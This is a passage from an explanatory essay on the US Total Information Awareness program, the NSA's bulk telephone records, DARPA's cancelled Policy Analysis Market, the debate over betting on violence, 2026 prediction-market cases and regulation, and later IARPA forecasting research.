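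4. It blocks further queries that would let the analyst work out who they are, for example by adding ages and towns until only one person fits (inference control).
5. If the evidence is strong enough and the analyst obtains the necessary authority, the appliance releases identifying details.
6. The appliance records every query in an audit trail that nobody can alter, so that inspectors can detect misuse later.

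The Council found serious gaps in this design. Its developers suggested hiding individuals by combining people into groups of a fixed size and reporting only totals or averages, but they gave few details and did not explain what an analyst could do with such figures. The method also gave no protection once an authorised user had received someone's full linked records. Combining safe answers from two separate databases can also produce an unsafe one. The developers recognised this problem, and their design included another appliance to guard the combined data.

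Even if engineers closed these gaps, officials would still have to look at innocent people's records to clear them, because no profile of a terrorist is close to perfect and some innocent people will always match. An airport scanner can protect privacy by reporting only whether a passenger has a weapon, without showing anyone the passenger's body, but no similar scan exists for terrorists. For this reason the National Research Council called privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms". In the earlier example, even two fully independent tests would lead officials to about ten innocent people for every plotter.

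Still, selective revelation could have reduced the harm considerably. Officials who learn the names of 30,000 innocent people intrude on far fewer lives than officials who can browse the records of 300 million. An audit trail would also have addressed the fear that someone might use the system to look up a neighbour or a political opponent. No one knows whether the appliance could have done this in practice, because PARC's work on it ended when Congress cut the funding. By 2008 no prototype had been made public, although the operators of other systems, such as a police database called MATRIX, kept promising selective revelation without any research to support it.

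Congress ended the privacy research and, in the National Research Council's judgement, also drove the Defense Department's data mining out of public view and freed it from earlier legal restrictions. The criticism about secrecy is fair, but the one about restrictions is somewhat too strong, because the 2004 act set its own limits. Taipale had already predicted a "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties in 2003, reasoning that work without public oversight would probably lack technical protections for privacy. In 2008 the council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the government's existing programs for detecting terrorists in databases.

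Congress could have kept the privacy research at DARPA despite the public anger, as it did with four of Poindexter's other projects. The public probably lost little security when the program closed, because it was doubtful that the broad searches would work and many of the other tools survived. But it lost a chance to learn from published research whether such searches could protect privacy.

### What the NSA's telephone records showed

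The NSA's collection of telephone records is a partial check on how useful this data was. The agency began collecting the records in bulk in late 2001 under orders from the President. From 2006 it collected them under orders from a secret court that relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what people said.

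Before an analyst could search these records for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, these three steps would reach a million numbers.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program through *The Guardian* in June 2013. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014) gave Congress the findings of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that he chaired. The board had seen classified evidence but found no threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. It knew of no case in which the records had directly helped discover an unknown plot or disrupt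 an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

The program gave investigators further leads on people they already suspected, and sometimes reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection. But the leads largely duplicated what the FBI was finding by other means.

These results weaken the case for Total Information Awareness, because the NSA had the easier job. It started from suspicious phone numbers, the kind of search that the National Research Council favoured, and had years of nearly complete records. Even so, holding everyone's records added little to what investigators could get by requesting a suspect's. The comparison is imperfect because Poindexter wanted to combine many kinds of data, and his system might have found connections that telephone records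 alone could not show.

Medine reported that the NSA had broken the court's rules several times, but mostly by accident, and that the board had seen no sign of officials using the records to harass or blackmail anyone. The board still thought the collection seriously harmed privacy and could discourage people from calling journalists or advocacy groups. It also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the program, because the law covered records relevant to a particular investigation and the NSA was collecting everyone's. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis.

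The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended ending the program, and later recorded that Congress did so in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Public anger had again led Congress to end a surveillance program, but this time an independent body had examined the secret evidence of the program's value before Congress decided.

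## Why was the Policy Analysis Market cancelled in a day?

The Policy Analysis Market lasted about one day after the public outcry began, compared with more than ten months for Total Information Awareness. The market was much smaller and would not have searched anybody's records, but Senators Wyden and Dorgan described it as a place to bet on assassinations and terrorist attacks. That description fit part of what its designers planned, though most of it was more mundane.

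### The planned market

The market would have covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Every quarter, traders would have forecast five things about each country: its military activity, political instability and economic growth, and American military activity and financial involvement there. Hanson also lists wider quantities: American economic output, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. With a few miscellaneous questions the designers had not yet chosen, there would have been about a hundred basic markets.

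The designers had first hoped to cover the whole world. They settled for one region because of how much the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research firm that was to judge afterwards how unstable each country had been, charged for the work.

The market's new feature was contracts on combinations of events. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the market's website that combines two questions, whether Jordan's monarchy would be overthrown and whether Iraq's government would survive a month of war. Four contracts cover the possible outcomes, and their prices add up to $1.

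| | Iraqi government survives the month | Iraqi government falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

At these invented prices, the overall chance of an overthrow in Jordan is 35%. But the chance is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60% if the Iraqi government survives the month, and only 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 10% if it falls. A military planner would learn much more from the last two figures than from the first, although they would not prove that a long war in Iraq would cause a revolution in Jordan.

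Eight yes-or-no questions have 2⁸ = 256 possible combined outcomes, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Net Exchange, the small firm doing the work, first adapted a type of market it already ran, in which people trade packages of items. When a dozen students tested it, they made about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". With so many possible packages, a student would seldom have found another to take the other side of a trade.

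The team then tried an automated market maker, software that always offers to buy or sell any combination at its current price, so traders never have to wait for a partner. In laboratory experiments, six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes, enough to cover eight yes-or-no questions. (Eight questions have 256 possible combinations of answers, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the last follows from the other 255.) The market maker was the most accurate of the methods the team compared.

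Software like this loses money on average to well-informed traders, because it keeps offering them prices they know are wrong. The team had budgeted $50,000 for these losses, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. Looney gives the limit as $100.

The designers also considered running the market inside the government, where nobody could have accused them of inviting terrorists to trade. They decided against it because the law made it hard for agencies to pay each other based on the outcome of a bet, and because no single agency was keen to take part.

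### Funding and timetable

The project began before 11 September and before Poindexter came to DARPA. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's quantum computing program, persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. DARPA asked for proposals in May 2001, and by December it had chosen two firms, Net Exchange and Neoteric Technologies. It had planned to keep only one after six months, but more money became available and both continued in autumn 2002. That year DARPA put the research, which it later named FutureMAP, into Poindexter's new office. In summer 2003 about six more teams received $100,000 each.

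Neoteric set up demonstration markets on the SARS epidemic and on the government's colour-coded terrorist threat level. Hanson mentions them together with a June 2002 conference, but the SARS market must have come later, because the disease first appeared that November. *DARPA's FutureMAP* (Wolf, 2003) quotes a prospectus that gives 30 March 2003 as the opening date of the threat-level market. Traders in that market used play money.

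Accounts of the cost also differ. Wyden said on 28 July that DARPA had spent $600,000 on the Policy Analysis Market and planned to spend another $149,000. The next day he put the spending at about $650,000. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) treated nearly the whole $750,000 as already spent, and the Associated Press reported $750,000 as the amount approved for all of FutureMAP. The AP's figure is too low if Hanson is right that two firms each had second-phase contracts of about $750,000. By his figures, Net Exchange had spent roughly $700,000 in all, which is reasonably close to what Wyden reported.

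The $8 million that angered the senators was a request for the whole of FutureMAP, with $3 million for 2004 and $5 million for 2005. Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, was therefore wrong to say that the government had committed $8 million to create a website.

The most important disagreement is about who would have traded, and when.

| | Market's website | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Registration opens | 1 August 2003 | 1 August 2003 |
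| First traders | Up to 1,000 people with their own money | 100 testers, each given $100 |
| Trading begins | 1 October 2003 | 1 September 2003 |
| Expansion | At least 10,000 traders by 1 January 2004 | Public trading from 1 January 2004 |

Hanson says the team had scaled back its plans because of doubts about funding. A remark by Dorgan lends this some support. He quoted the head of the project as telling *The Wall Street Journal* that it would be easy to sign up "the first 100". If Hanson is right, the website was out of date, and the senators were attacking a larger launch than the team then intended.

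### From Monday morning to Tuesday noon

The senators found the market because they were already investigating Poindexter's office. DARPA's May report, which Wyden's amendment had required, illustrated FutureMAP with the example of a market on whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the next year. Wyden said he wrote to ask for details and got no answer. He and Dorgan then spent a couple of weeks studying what DARPA and Net Exchange had put online.

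On Monday 28 July they wrote to Poindexter demanding that he stop the project, and held a news conference. Dorgan told the Senate that day that the news conference was in the morning, but Mark (2003), in *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*, put it in the late afternoon. Dorgan is probably right, since he was there and spoke only hours later.

In *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), the two senators showed reporters sample trading screens from the market's website. The screens listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the King of Jordan, a North Korean missile attack and American recognition of Palestine. According to the website, DARPA would not know who the traders were. Wyden asked what would stop terrorists from betting on their own plans to make money or to mislead the authorities.

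The senators admitted that they were relying only on the website and did not know the details. Wyden thought the losers would pay the winners, so he overlooked the subsidy, which would have given him another reason to object to the use of taxpayers' money.

DARPA did comment before the cancellation, although Hanson writes that "DARPA said nothing." A spokesman told Roll Call that a reply to the senators' letter was not ready. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Poindexter or other senior officials, but its article *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003) quoted a written statement in which DARPA said that markets often predicted such things as election results better than expert opinion did. In the passages that reporters quoted, DARPA did not mention the limit on bets or the 100 testers. It also described the research as a way to predict and prevent terrorist attacks, which must have seemed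 to confirm the senators' charges. Hanson is right in the narrower sense that DARPA did not correct the senators' account.

Within a couple of hours of the news conference, the sample events had disappeared from the website. Dorgan said the Defense Department had removed them, while Hulse (2003), in *Pentagon Prepares a Futures Market on Terror Attacks* for *The New York Times*, said the White House had. The removal did not help the program, because the senators had already copied the screens and could now point out that someone had tried to hide them.

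Hulse's report ran on the front page on Tuesday morning. In *Trading in Death*, a speech to the Senate, Daschle (2003) held up enlarged copies of the screens, which showed a contract on Arafat's assassination priced at 23 cents. He asked the administration to apologise to the families of the 11 September victims. Republicans objected too. According to the Associated Press, their Senate leader, Bill Frist, asked two committee chairmen to make sure that the market got no money.

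One of the two was John Warner, who called Tether and then announced at a hearing that the market would end. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, a list on Hanson's website, includes a Dow Jones report of the announcement from 11:26 a.m. Washington time. At 12:19 p.m., Reuters reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, had told a different Senate committee that the program would be terminated. Wolfowitz also joked that DARPA had perhaps become "too imaginative". The Washington Times (2003) reported that he had learned of the market from a newspaper on his way to the hearing, so he can't have had time to examine it.

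Hanson attributes the cancellation to Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense. Warner and Wolfowitz announced it first, but a Reuters headline from the next day suggests that Rumsfeld claimed the decision as his own.

DARPA gave its official reasons that afternoon or evening in *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003). It ended the small-business research contracts "for convenience", a legal term meaning the government is stopping the work without accusing the contractor of any fault. Tether said the program faced daunting challenges, including whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether enemies could manipulate the market. But DARPA had raised both questions on Monday, when it still planned to continue at least until the end of the financial year. Nobody had learned anything new about them overnight, so they do not explain why DARPA cancelled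 the program on Tuesday.

Hanson also misdates Poindexter's resignation, placing it the day after the cancellation. When reporters asked Tether on Tuesday whether Poindexter would keep his job, Tether replied, "I don't see why not." On Thursday, an unnamed official told AFP that Poindexter would offer his resignation within a few weeks (*Poindexter to resign*, 2003), which he did.

### What brought it down so quickly

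Poindexter blamed the examples, complaining in his resignation letter, as quoted by CBS News, that a contractor had used "extremely bad examples that had not been approved". Hanson says that Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had put Arafat and the North Korean missiles in the faint background of a sample screen as colourful examples of possible miscellaneous questions. North Korea was outside the region that the market would cover. Looney agrees that assassinations were not on the official list of likely markets.

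The examples did great damage, since nearly every critic quoted them, but DARPA itself had supplied other offensive material, the biological attack on Israel, in its report to Congress. In *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, Wyden and Dorgan (2003) objected on Tuesday that people could bet on how many American soldiers would die, a number Hanson lists among the planned forecasts. American troops were dying in Iraq at the time. Hanson denies that the team planned to take bets on individual terrorist attacks, and he is probably right, but anyone who had read DARPA's report and the website could reasonably have believed it. A more careful website would have given the senators weaker material, but still enough for a news conference.

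The market drew scrutiny because Poindexter was involved. It was not his idea, and Nextgov's *Poindexter leaving DARPA* (2003) noted that DARPA had issued the original request for proposals before he took charge. If the research had stayed in another part of the agency, Wyden would have had much less reason to study it. Neoteric's market on terrorist threat levels had been online for months without causing a scandal, though its play money and less shocking subject may also have protected it. Once the news was out, Poindexter's name made the market harder to defend. In the debate on Tuesday, Senator Richard Durbin asked Daschle whether this was the same John Poindexter who had been involved in Iran-Contra and in the plan to search medical and financial records.

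The dispute over funding helps to explain the senators' timing, because negotiators would soon choose between the House's budget and the Senate's, which gave Poindexter's programs no money. Wyden said that he and Dorgan were acting now because registration would open within days and because they wanted the Senate's version to prevail. Even after the market was cancelled, he wanted to "close the Poindexter umbrella", as quoted by OODA Loop (2003). The senators therefore had a reason to make the market look as bad as possible, whatever they thought of it. But the Pentagon had no budgetary reason to act by Tuesday noon, since it could have waited for the negotiators to decide.

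The best explanation for the speed, given by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, is that the program was too small to be worth defending. FutureMAP's request for 2004 was $3 million, or 0.1% of DARPA's budget of about $3 billion, and senators of both parties said they had barely noticed it. No agency was waiting to use the results, whereas Total Information Awareness already had hundreds of users. In the release announcing the cancellation, DARPA insisted that research on other tools for predicting terrorism should continue. It may have given up the market at once in the hope of protecting the programs it cared about more.

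It is unclear whether a good explanation could have saved the market. Warner knew of some points in its favour when he announced its end at a hearing. He said there that nobody had tried to keep it secret and that it followed a successful program at a leading research institute, CNN reported. Economists and journalists began to defend the idea in print on Wednesday and Thursday, after the market had been cancelled. *Betting On Terror* (Bailey, 2003), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, appeared on Wednesday.

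A week later, careful readers still did not know what DARPA had planned. In *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Daniel (2003) was unsure whether the public could have traded or whether the market would have included contracts on assassinations. He suspected the whole project was disinformation, partly because its website seemed to have only five static pages so close to launch.

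Promptly explaining the limit on bets would have answered the charge that terrorists could grow rich from the market, and might have given the designers a few more days. But an honest account of the market would have had to include its forecasts of American military deaths, and it is hard to imagine Frist or Warner defending those in the summer of 2003.

Some of the objections, such as the risk of manipulation, were serious enough that a careful review might also have ended or changed the market. Warner thought DARPA had not considered all the consequences. But the government did not carry out a careful review. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true, or whether it could remove the most offensive parts and keep the rest.

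## Were the objections to betting on violence right?

Critics' main objections to the Policy Analysis Market were that attackers could profit from it, that enemies could use it to mislead the government, that amateurs would replace professionals, and that making money from deaths is wrong whatever anyone learns from it. The fear that attackers would profit was mostly mistaken, because the bets were so small. The worries about deception and amateurs were partly right. The moral objection was much stronger against some of the planned contracts than against others.

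### Attackers could profit

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics at Columbia University, put this fear in economic terms in *Terrorism* (Stiglitz, 2003), two days after the cancellation. He pointed out that futures markets provide insurance as well as information, and that insurance can change what people want to happen. Someone who has insured a house for 110% of its value has a reason to burn it down. Similarly, a trader with a large bet on an attack would have a reason to carry it out, or at least to keep quiet about it.

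How strong that reason is depends on how much the market pays. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, described a type of automated market maker called a market scoring rule, and its logarithmic version makes the sum easy to work out. The software raises its price as people buy. A number called b sets how much money it takes to move the price. If each contract pays $1 when an event happens, moving the price from p to q costs

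b × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

and the trader receives b × ln[q(1 − p) / p(1 − q)] contracts.

Suppose that b is $50 and that a contract on an attack trades at 10 cents, implying a 10% chance. A buyer who moves the price to 50 cents pays 50 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = $29.39 for about 110 contracts. If the buyer then carries out the attack, the contracts pay $109.86, for a profit of about $80. Buying until the price was almost $1 would raise the profit to about $115, and opening extra accounts would not win any more from the software. The attacker could win more only if other traders kept betting against an attack.

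These figures are invented, but they fit the planned limit of a few tens of dollars a bet and the $50,000 budget for the software's losses. No one would organise an attack for $80, and an attacker who bet on it would push up the price, giving the authorities a hint. Stiglitz's other complaint about insurance, that rich and sophisticated people could hedge against terrorism while other Americans remained exposed, also fails because nobody can insure a business or a fortune with bets this small.

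The objection would have become stronger if the market had grown, and the senators had no guarantee that a successful market would stay small. Every amount in the example rises in proportion to b, so the same trade would earn an attacker about $800,000 if b were $500,000.

### Enemies could mislead the government

Someone who places a false bet expects to lose money. Suppose the right estimate of the chance of an attack is 10%, and an enemy pushes the price to 50% to cause alarm. A trader who knows better can push it back to 10% by buying contracts that pay if there is no attack.

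| | Manipulator (10% to 50%) | Informed trader (50% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the contracts | $29.39 | $80.47 |
| Result if there is an attack | Gains $80.47 | Loses $80.47 |
| Result if there is no attack | Loses $29.39 | Gains $29.39 |
| Average result if 10% is correct | Loses $18.40 | Gains $18.40 |

The manipulator's average loss equals the informed trader's average gain, so other people can make money by correcting false bets. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which traders do not know which price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are, the more an informed trader can earn, so more people make the effort to become informed. As a result, the price can be more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

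But $18.40 is very little for an enemy to lose or an expert to gain. The small bets that made the market useless to an attacker looking for profit also made it cheap to manipulate. The same formula implies that a group planning an attack could push the market's price on that attack from 10% to 1% for about $115, all of which it would lose when the attack took place. A larger b would make manipulation more expensive and correcting the price more profitable, but it would also increase an attacker's profits and the cost to taxpayers, so no choice of b fully answers both objections.

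Stiglitz thought that manipulation was most likely where few people trade. He also thought anonymity created a dilemma, because it would let an enemy create a false sense of security or alarm, but without it anyone who knew about a plot would be afraid to trade on it. Hanson's scoring rule partly addresses the problem of few traders, since it works even with a single trader, whom it rewards for an accurate estimate. But it can't supply the informed people needed to correct a false price, and it doesn't resolve the dilemma over anonymity.

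### What the manipulation experiments found

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested market manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Their subjects traded an asset that could pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount that it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they knew enough to work out the correct amount. In some sessions, the experimenters paid certain traders extra if the typical price was high. These traders tried to push prices up, but the others expected this and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

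Oprea, Porter and other colleagues then added observers, who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed the value they had been told to promote. They tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate. Attempts outside the laboratory have mostly failed too. Rhode and Strumpf studied political betting markets and found that speculative attacks moved prices at first, but that prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

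In all these cases the manipulators had to bear their own trading losses, which a terrorist group might be happy to do. Porter and two other economists therefore designed an experiment to favour the manipulator as much as possible. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave eight traders a hint each about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each hint had a two-thirds chance of being right. The manipulator differed from those in the earlier experiments in three ways:

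- The manipulator knew the true value for certain.
- The manipulator had a third of all the money in the market.
- The experimenters ignored the manipulator's trading losses and paid only for misleading the forecasters who were watching.

Under these conditions the market failed. In the session with manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints combined was 0.02, compared with 0.69 in one session without manipulators and 0.59 in another, where traders had more cash. Average prices in the manipulated session stayed between 46 and 72 in all 20 rounds, so the manipulators seem to have made the price uninformative rather than pushed it close to the wrong extreme. The offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted still contained some information.

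Four of the 20 rounds had no active manipulator, although the traders didn't know which four. Average prices in those rounds were between 56 and 63, while the combined hints implied about 6 in one round and between 80 and 99 in the others. Four rounds are too few to prove much, but the possibility of manipulation alone may have been enough to make the prices inaccurate. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, an experiment on how managers use such markets, found that managers who suspected manipulation trusted the market less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

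These results make the senators' worry more reasonable than the market's defenders allowed. The 100 testers in the planned test phase would have had $10,000 between them, so someone with another $5,000 would have held a third of the money, as the manipulator did in the experiment. Outsiders could not have joined that phase, and the limit on bets would have slowed them down later. Still, a rich enemy with many accounts could probably have made some prices useless for a while. Officials would then have lost a source of information, and any who trusted the prices without checking other intelligence could have left a target unprotected.

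### Amateurs would replace professionals

Stiglitz asked whether Poindexter really believed that 1,000 traders had information about terrorism that the FBI and CIA had missed. If they did, he wrote, the government should investigate them instead of rewarding them. Senator Dorgan made a similar point in a letter to *The Washington Post*, *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003). He argued that no responsible official would base life-and-death decisions on market prices, and he cited the ruined investors of the dot-com boom and Enron as evidence of how badly markets can fail.

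"Replace" is too strong, because DARPA was not proposing to dismiss any intelligence analysts. A market price would have given them one more estimate to consider. How useful that estimate would have been depends on who has the relevant knowledge. Stiglitz accepted that markets can forecast harvests and elections fairly well, because each farmer knows about his own crop and each voter knows how he and his friends will vote. Similarly, Deck and his co-authors mention that an internal market at Hewlett-Packard predicted sales better than the company's usual methods.

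Knowledge about political instability in Jordan or Egypt is at least partly spread among many people. Merchants, journalists, diplomats and scholars each know something about a country's economy and public mood, and most of it isn't secret. But only a few people know about a terrorist plot, and they have strong reasons to keep quiet. Stiglitz's argument is therefore convincing about plots but not about most of the roughly one hundred basic forecasts the designers had planned.

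Forecasts of attacks have a further problem, which DARPA itself had raised. A useful warning can prevent the event that the trader is betting on. Suppose a contract pays $100 if an attack happens, and traders expect the authorities to stop nine attacks out of ten once a high price alerts them. Even someone who was certain of a plot would value the contract at only $10, so they would have no reason to push the price high enough to cause alarm. The market could instead cancel all bets and return the money whenever the government took extra precautions, but then a trader whose warning saved lives would earn nothing for it. Forecasts of economic growth or unrest suffer much less from this problem, because a warning seldom enables the American government to prevent a recession or a riot abroad.

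### Profiting from deaths is wrong whatever it teaches

None of these replies would have satisfied Dorgan, who complained in the same letter that the market's academic defenders had "sidestepped the moral question". He called it "morally bankrupt" for the government to let people win money by guessing when soldiers and foreign leaders would die. Many newspapers agreed. Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, report that one newspaper called the market "grotesque", and *The Virginian-Pilot* ran a piece titled "Pentagon drowns in its own 'dead pool'".

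One reply is that society already lets life insurers, undertakers and arms manufacturers make money from events that involve death, and the government pays analysts to estimate how many soldiers will die in a battle. But the comparison is imperfect. Analysts do not earn more when more soldiers die, and a life insurance policy normally compensates someone who would suffer from the death, while a stranger who bets on it risks only the stake.

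A trader can also win by betting on peace. In the worked example, the informed trader makes $29.39 if there is no attack. But someone has to take the other side of that bet, and that person (or the government's software) gains if people die.

The best defence of the market is that its information might save lives. If it did, refusing to collect it would let people die, and objectors would have to explain why avoiding an offensive bet mattered more than saving those people. But in July 2003 nobody had shown that the market would save anyone, so its defenders were asking the public to accept something offensive for an unproven benefit. Dorgan thought the market would be wrong even if it worked. Evidence about accuracy can't refute his view, because his view is about what a government should be willing to do.

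The objection is strongest against bets on the assassination of a named person or on how many American soldiers will die. It hardly applies to the bets the designers had planned on Egypt's economic growth. DARPA could have dropped the contracts on deaths and kept the others, or used play money, as another of its contractors did. Either change would have addressed most of the moral objection, although dropping the contracts on military deaths would have removed forecasts a military planner might have wanted.

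### The private war markets of 2026

Stiglitz asked why private firms had not created such a market if it was a good idea. They have now done so, and the results support several of the critics' fears. Contracts on the conflict between the United States and Iran drew more than $832 million in trading in 2026, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

The same paper describes six newly created Polymarket accounts that made roughly $1.2 million by buying contracts for as little as ten cents in the hours before a strike. It dates these bets to Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, but this appears to be a mistake, because the pattern matches the bets that analysts noticed just before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. The traders may have had secret information or may have guessed well. Their profit was about 15,000 times the $80 in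 the worked example.

The clearest evidence about betting on secrets comes from a criminal case. Roberts (2026) reported in *Feds charge U.S. Army soldier who made $400,000 from Polymarket bets* that Gannon Van Dyke, an Army special forces master sergeant, helped plan and carry out the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he used classified information about the raid to make about $410,000 from 13 trades on Polymarket. They charged him on 23 April in the first federal indictment in the United States for insider trading on a prediction market. He pleaded not guilty five days later, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel* (2026). Cohen (2026) reported in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* that his trial was due to open on 7 December.

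Wyden and Dorgan feared that America's enemies would use the market to deceive Americans. If the charges are true, the case shows a different danger, which they did not stress. An American official who bets on a secret operation moves the price, and the target of the operation can see it. The accurate information that prediction markets are meant to produce could then get soldiers killed.

The moral objection has also lasted, even inside the companies that run these markets. Polymarket withdrew a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated, after many people objected. It also took down a contract on the rescue of American airmen shot down over Iran, and apologised for listing it.

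Kalshi, its main competitor, offered a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. The February strikes then killed him. Because Kalshi's rules were meant to stop people from profiting from a death, the exchange settled the contract at the last price before he died instead of paying in full, and refunded fees and some traders' losses. Many traders were angry, because Khamenei had left office. The rule also made the contract less useful to a government, which would want to know the chance that a leader will lose power. If a contract does not pay in full when a leader is killed, its price is not a good estimate of that chance.

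These markets are a poor guide to what would have happened in 2003, mainly because of their size. A soldier who made $410,000 from 13 trades averaged more than $31,000 a trade, far more than anyone could have staked on a bet in the Policy Analysis Market. A large market attracts people with valuable secrets because it can pay them well. It should also be harder to manipulate, because moving its prices takes more money. The 2026 cases therefore overstate the danger that insiders would have profited from DARPA's market, and may understate the danger of manipulation.

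Anonymity also differs, though less clearly. Traders in DARPA's market would have had to register, but the website promised that DARPA would not know who they were. On Polymarket, a trader could open several new accounts shortly before an attack without giving a name. American regulators will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. That should discourage insiders and manipulators. As Stiglitz predicted, it will also discourage anyone with honest but sensitive information.

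The questions are different too. Private exchanges make money from trading, so they have a reason to list dramatic questions with early deadlines, such as whether a strike will happen this week. DARPA mostly wanted quarterly estimates of instability and growth, and of how one event would affect another. The troubles of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether those forecasts would have been useful.

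### The rule of December 2026

American law has restricted contracts on violence for years, but ambiguously. Under the statute, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the commission's 2011 rule was stricter and said that an exchange "shall not list for trading" any contract involving these activities. The rule did not define the activities or specifically require the commission to consider the public interest, according to the law firm Cahill, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

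In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to replace this approach. The proposal defined gaming and set out a test for when a contract "involves" one of the listed activities. A contract that involved one would not automatically be contrary to the public interest. The commission would decide that separately, using a published list of factors. It considered reviving an older test, based on whether a contract served an economic purpose such as hedging, but described that test as controversial, hard to administer and of limited use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

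The commission approved the final rule on 4 December. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rule replaces the blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. The commission has 90 days to review a contract and can block it, according to EconoTimes. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026).

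The new rule will probably still keep most bets on violence off regulated exchanges, since the commission expects to reject nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. It would almost certainly reject a contract on Arafat's assassination, while one on Egypt's economic growth would not involve a listed activity. Contracts on a country's military activity or the overthrow of its government are harder to classify, and the Policy Analysis Market would have had many of these. The commission will have to judge them individually, which nobody did in July 2003.

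## What forecasting ability did the government lose?

American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market in 2010, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, and began a large forecasting tournament in 2011. The results are the best evidence of how useful the cancelled market might have been. They suggest that the cancellation delayed useful research by several years, but that officials would probably have ignored most of the market's forecasts.

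### The programs that came later

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) paid for most of this work. It funds research for the intelligence agencies, as DARPA does for the military, and it grew out of ARDA, the small office that took over much of Total Information Awareness.

The agencies' internal market ran on a classified network, where officials traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Forrest Nelson, a University of Iowa economist who worked on the Policy Analysis Market, said in Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004) that his group had hoped for a similar market on terrorist attacks inside the security agencies, with few traders and no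 outside audience.

IARPA's tournament, which ran until 2015, recruited members of the public instead. Five university and industry teams competed to forecast political events around the world, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Many of its forecasters answered prediction polls, in which people state a probability, while others traded in markets.

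IARPA also funded two prediction markets that Robin Hanson helped to build. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) compares them. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions on foreign events open at a time and about 300 users a month. It paid users for taking part but not for accuracy. Its replacement, SciCast, covered science and technology, and its builders planned for ten times as many questions and ten times as many users, who would not be paid.

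DAGGRE put into practice the bets on combinations of events that Hanson had designed for the Pentagon. He wrote in *Announcing: SciCast* that he had been unable to show the technology nine years earlier. Other markets had offered some combinations, but their prices could contradict each other. *See Our Combo Markets* explains that DAGGRE's software keeps its prices consistent. For example, if a coup with a recession has a 20% chance and a coup without one has a 30% chance, the price of a coup must imply a 50% chance.

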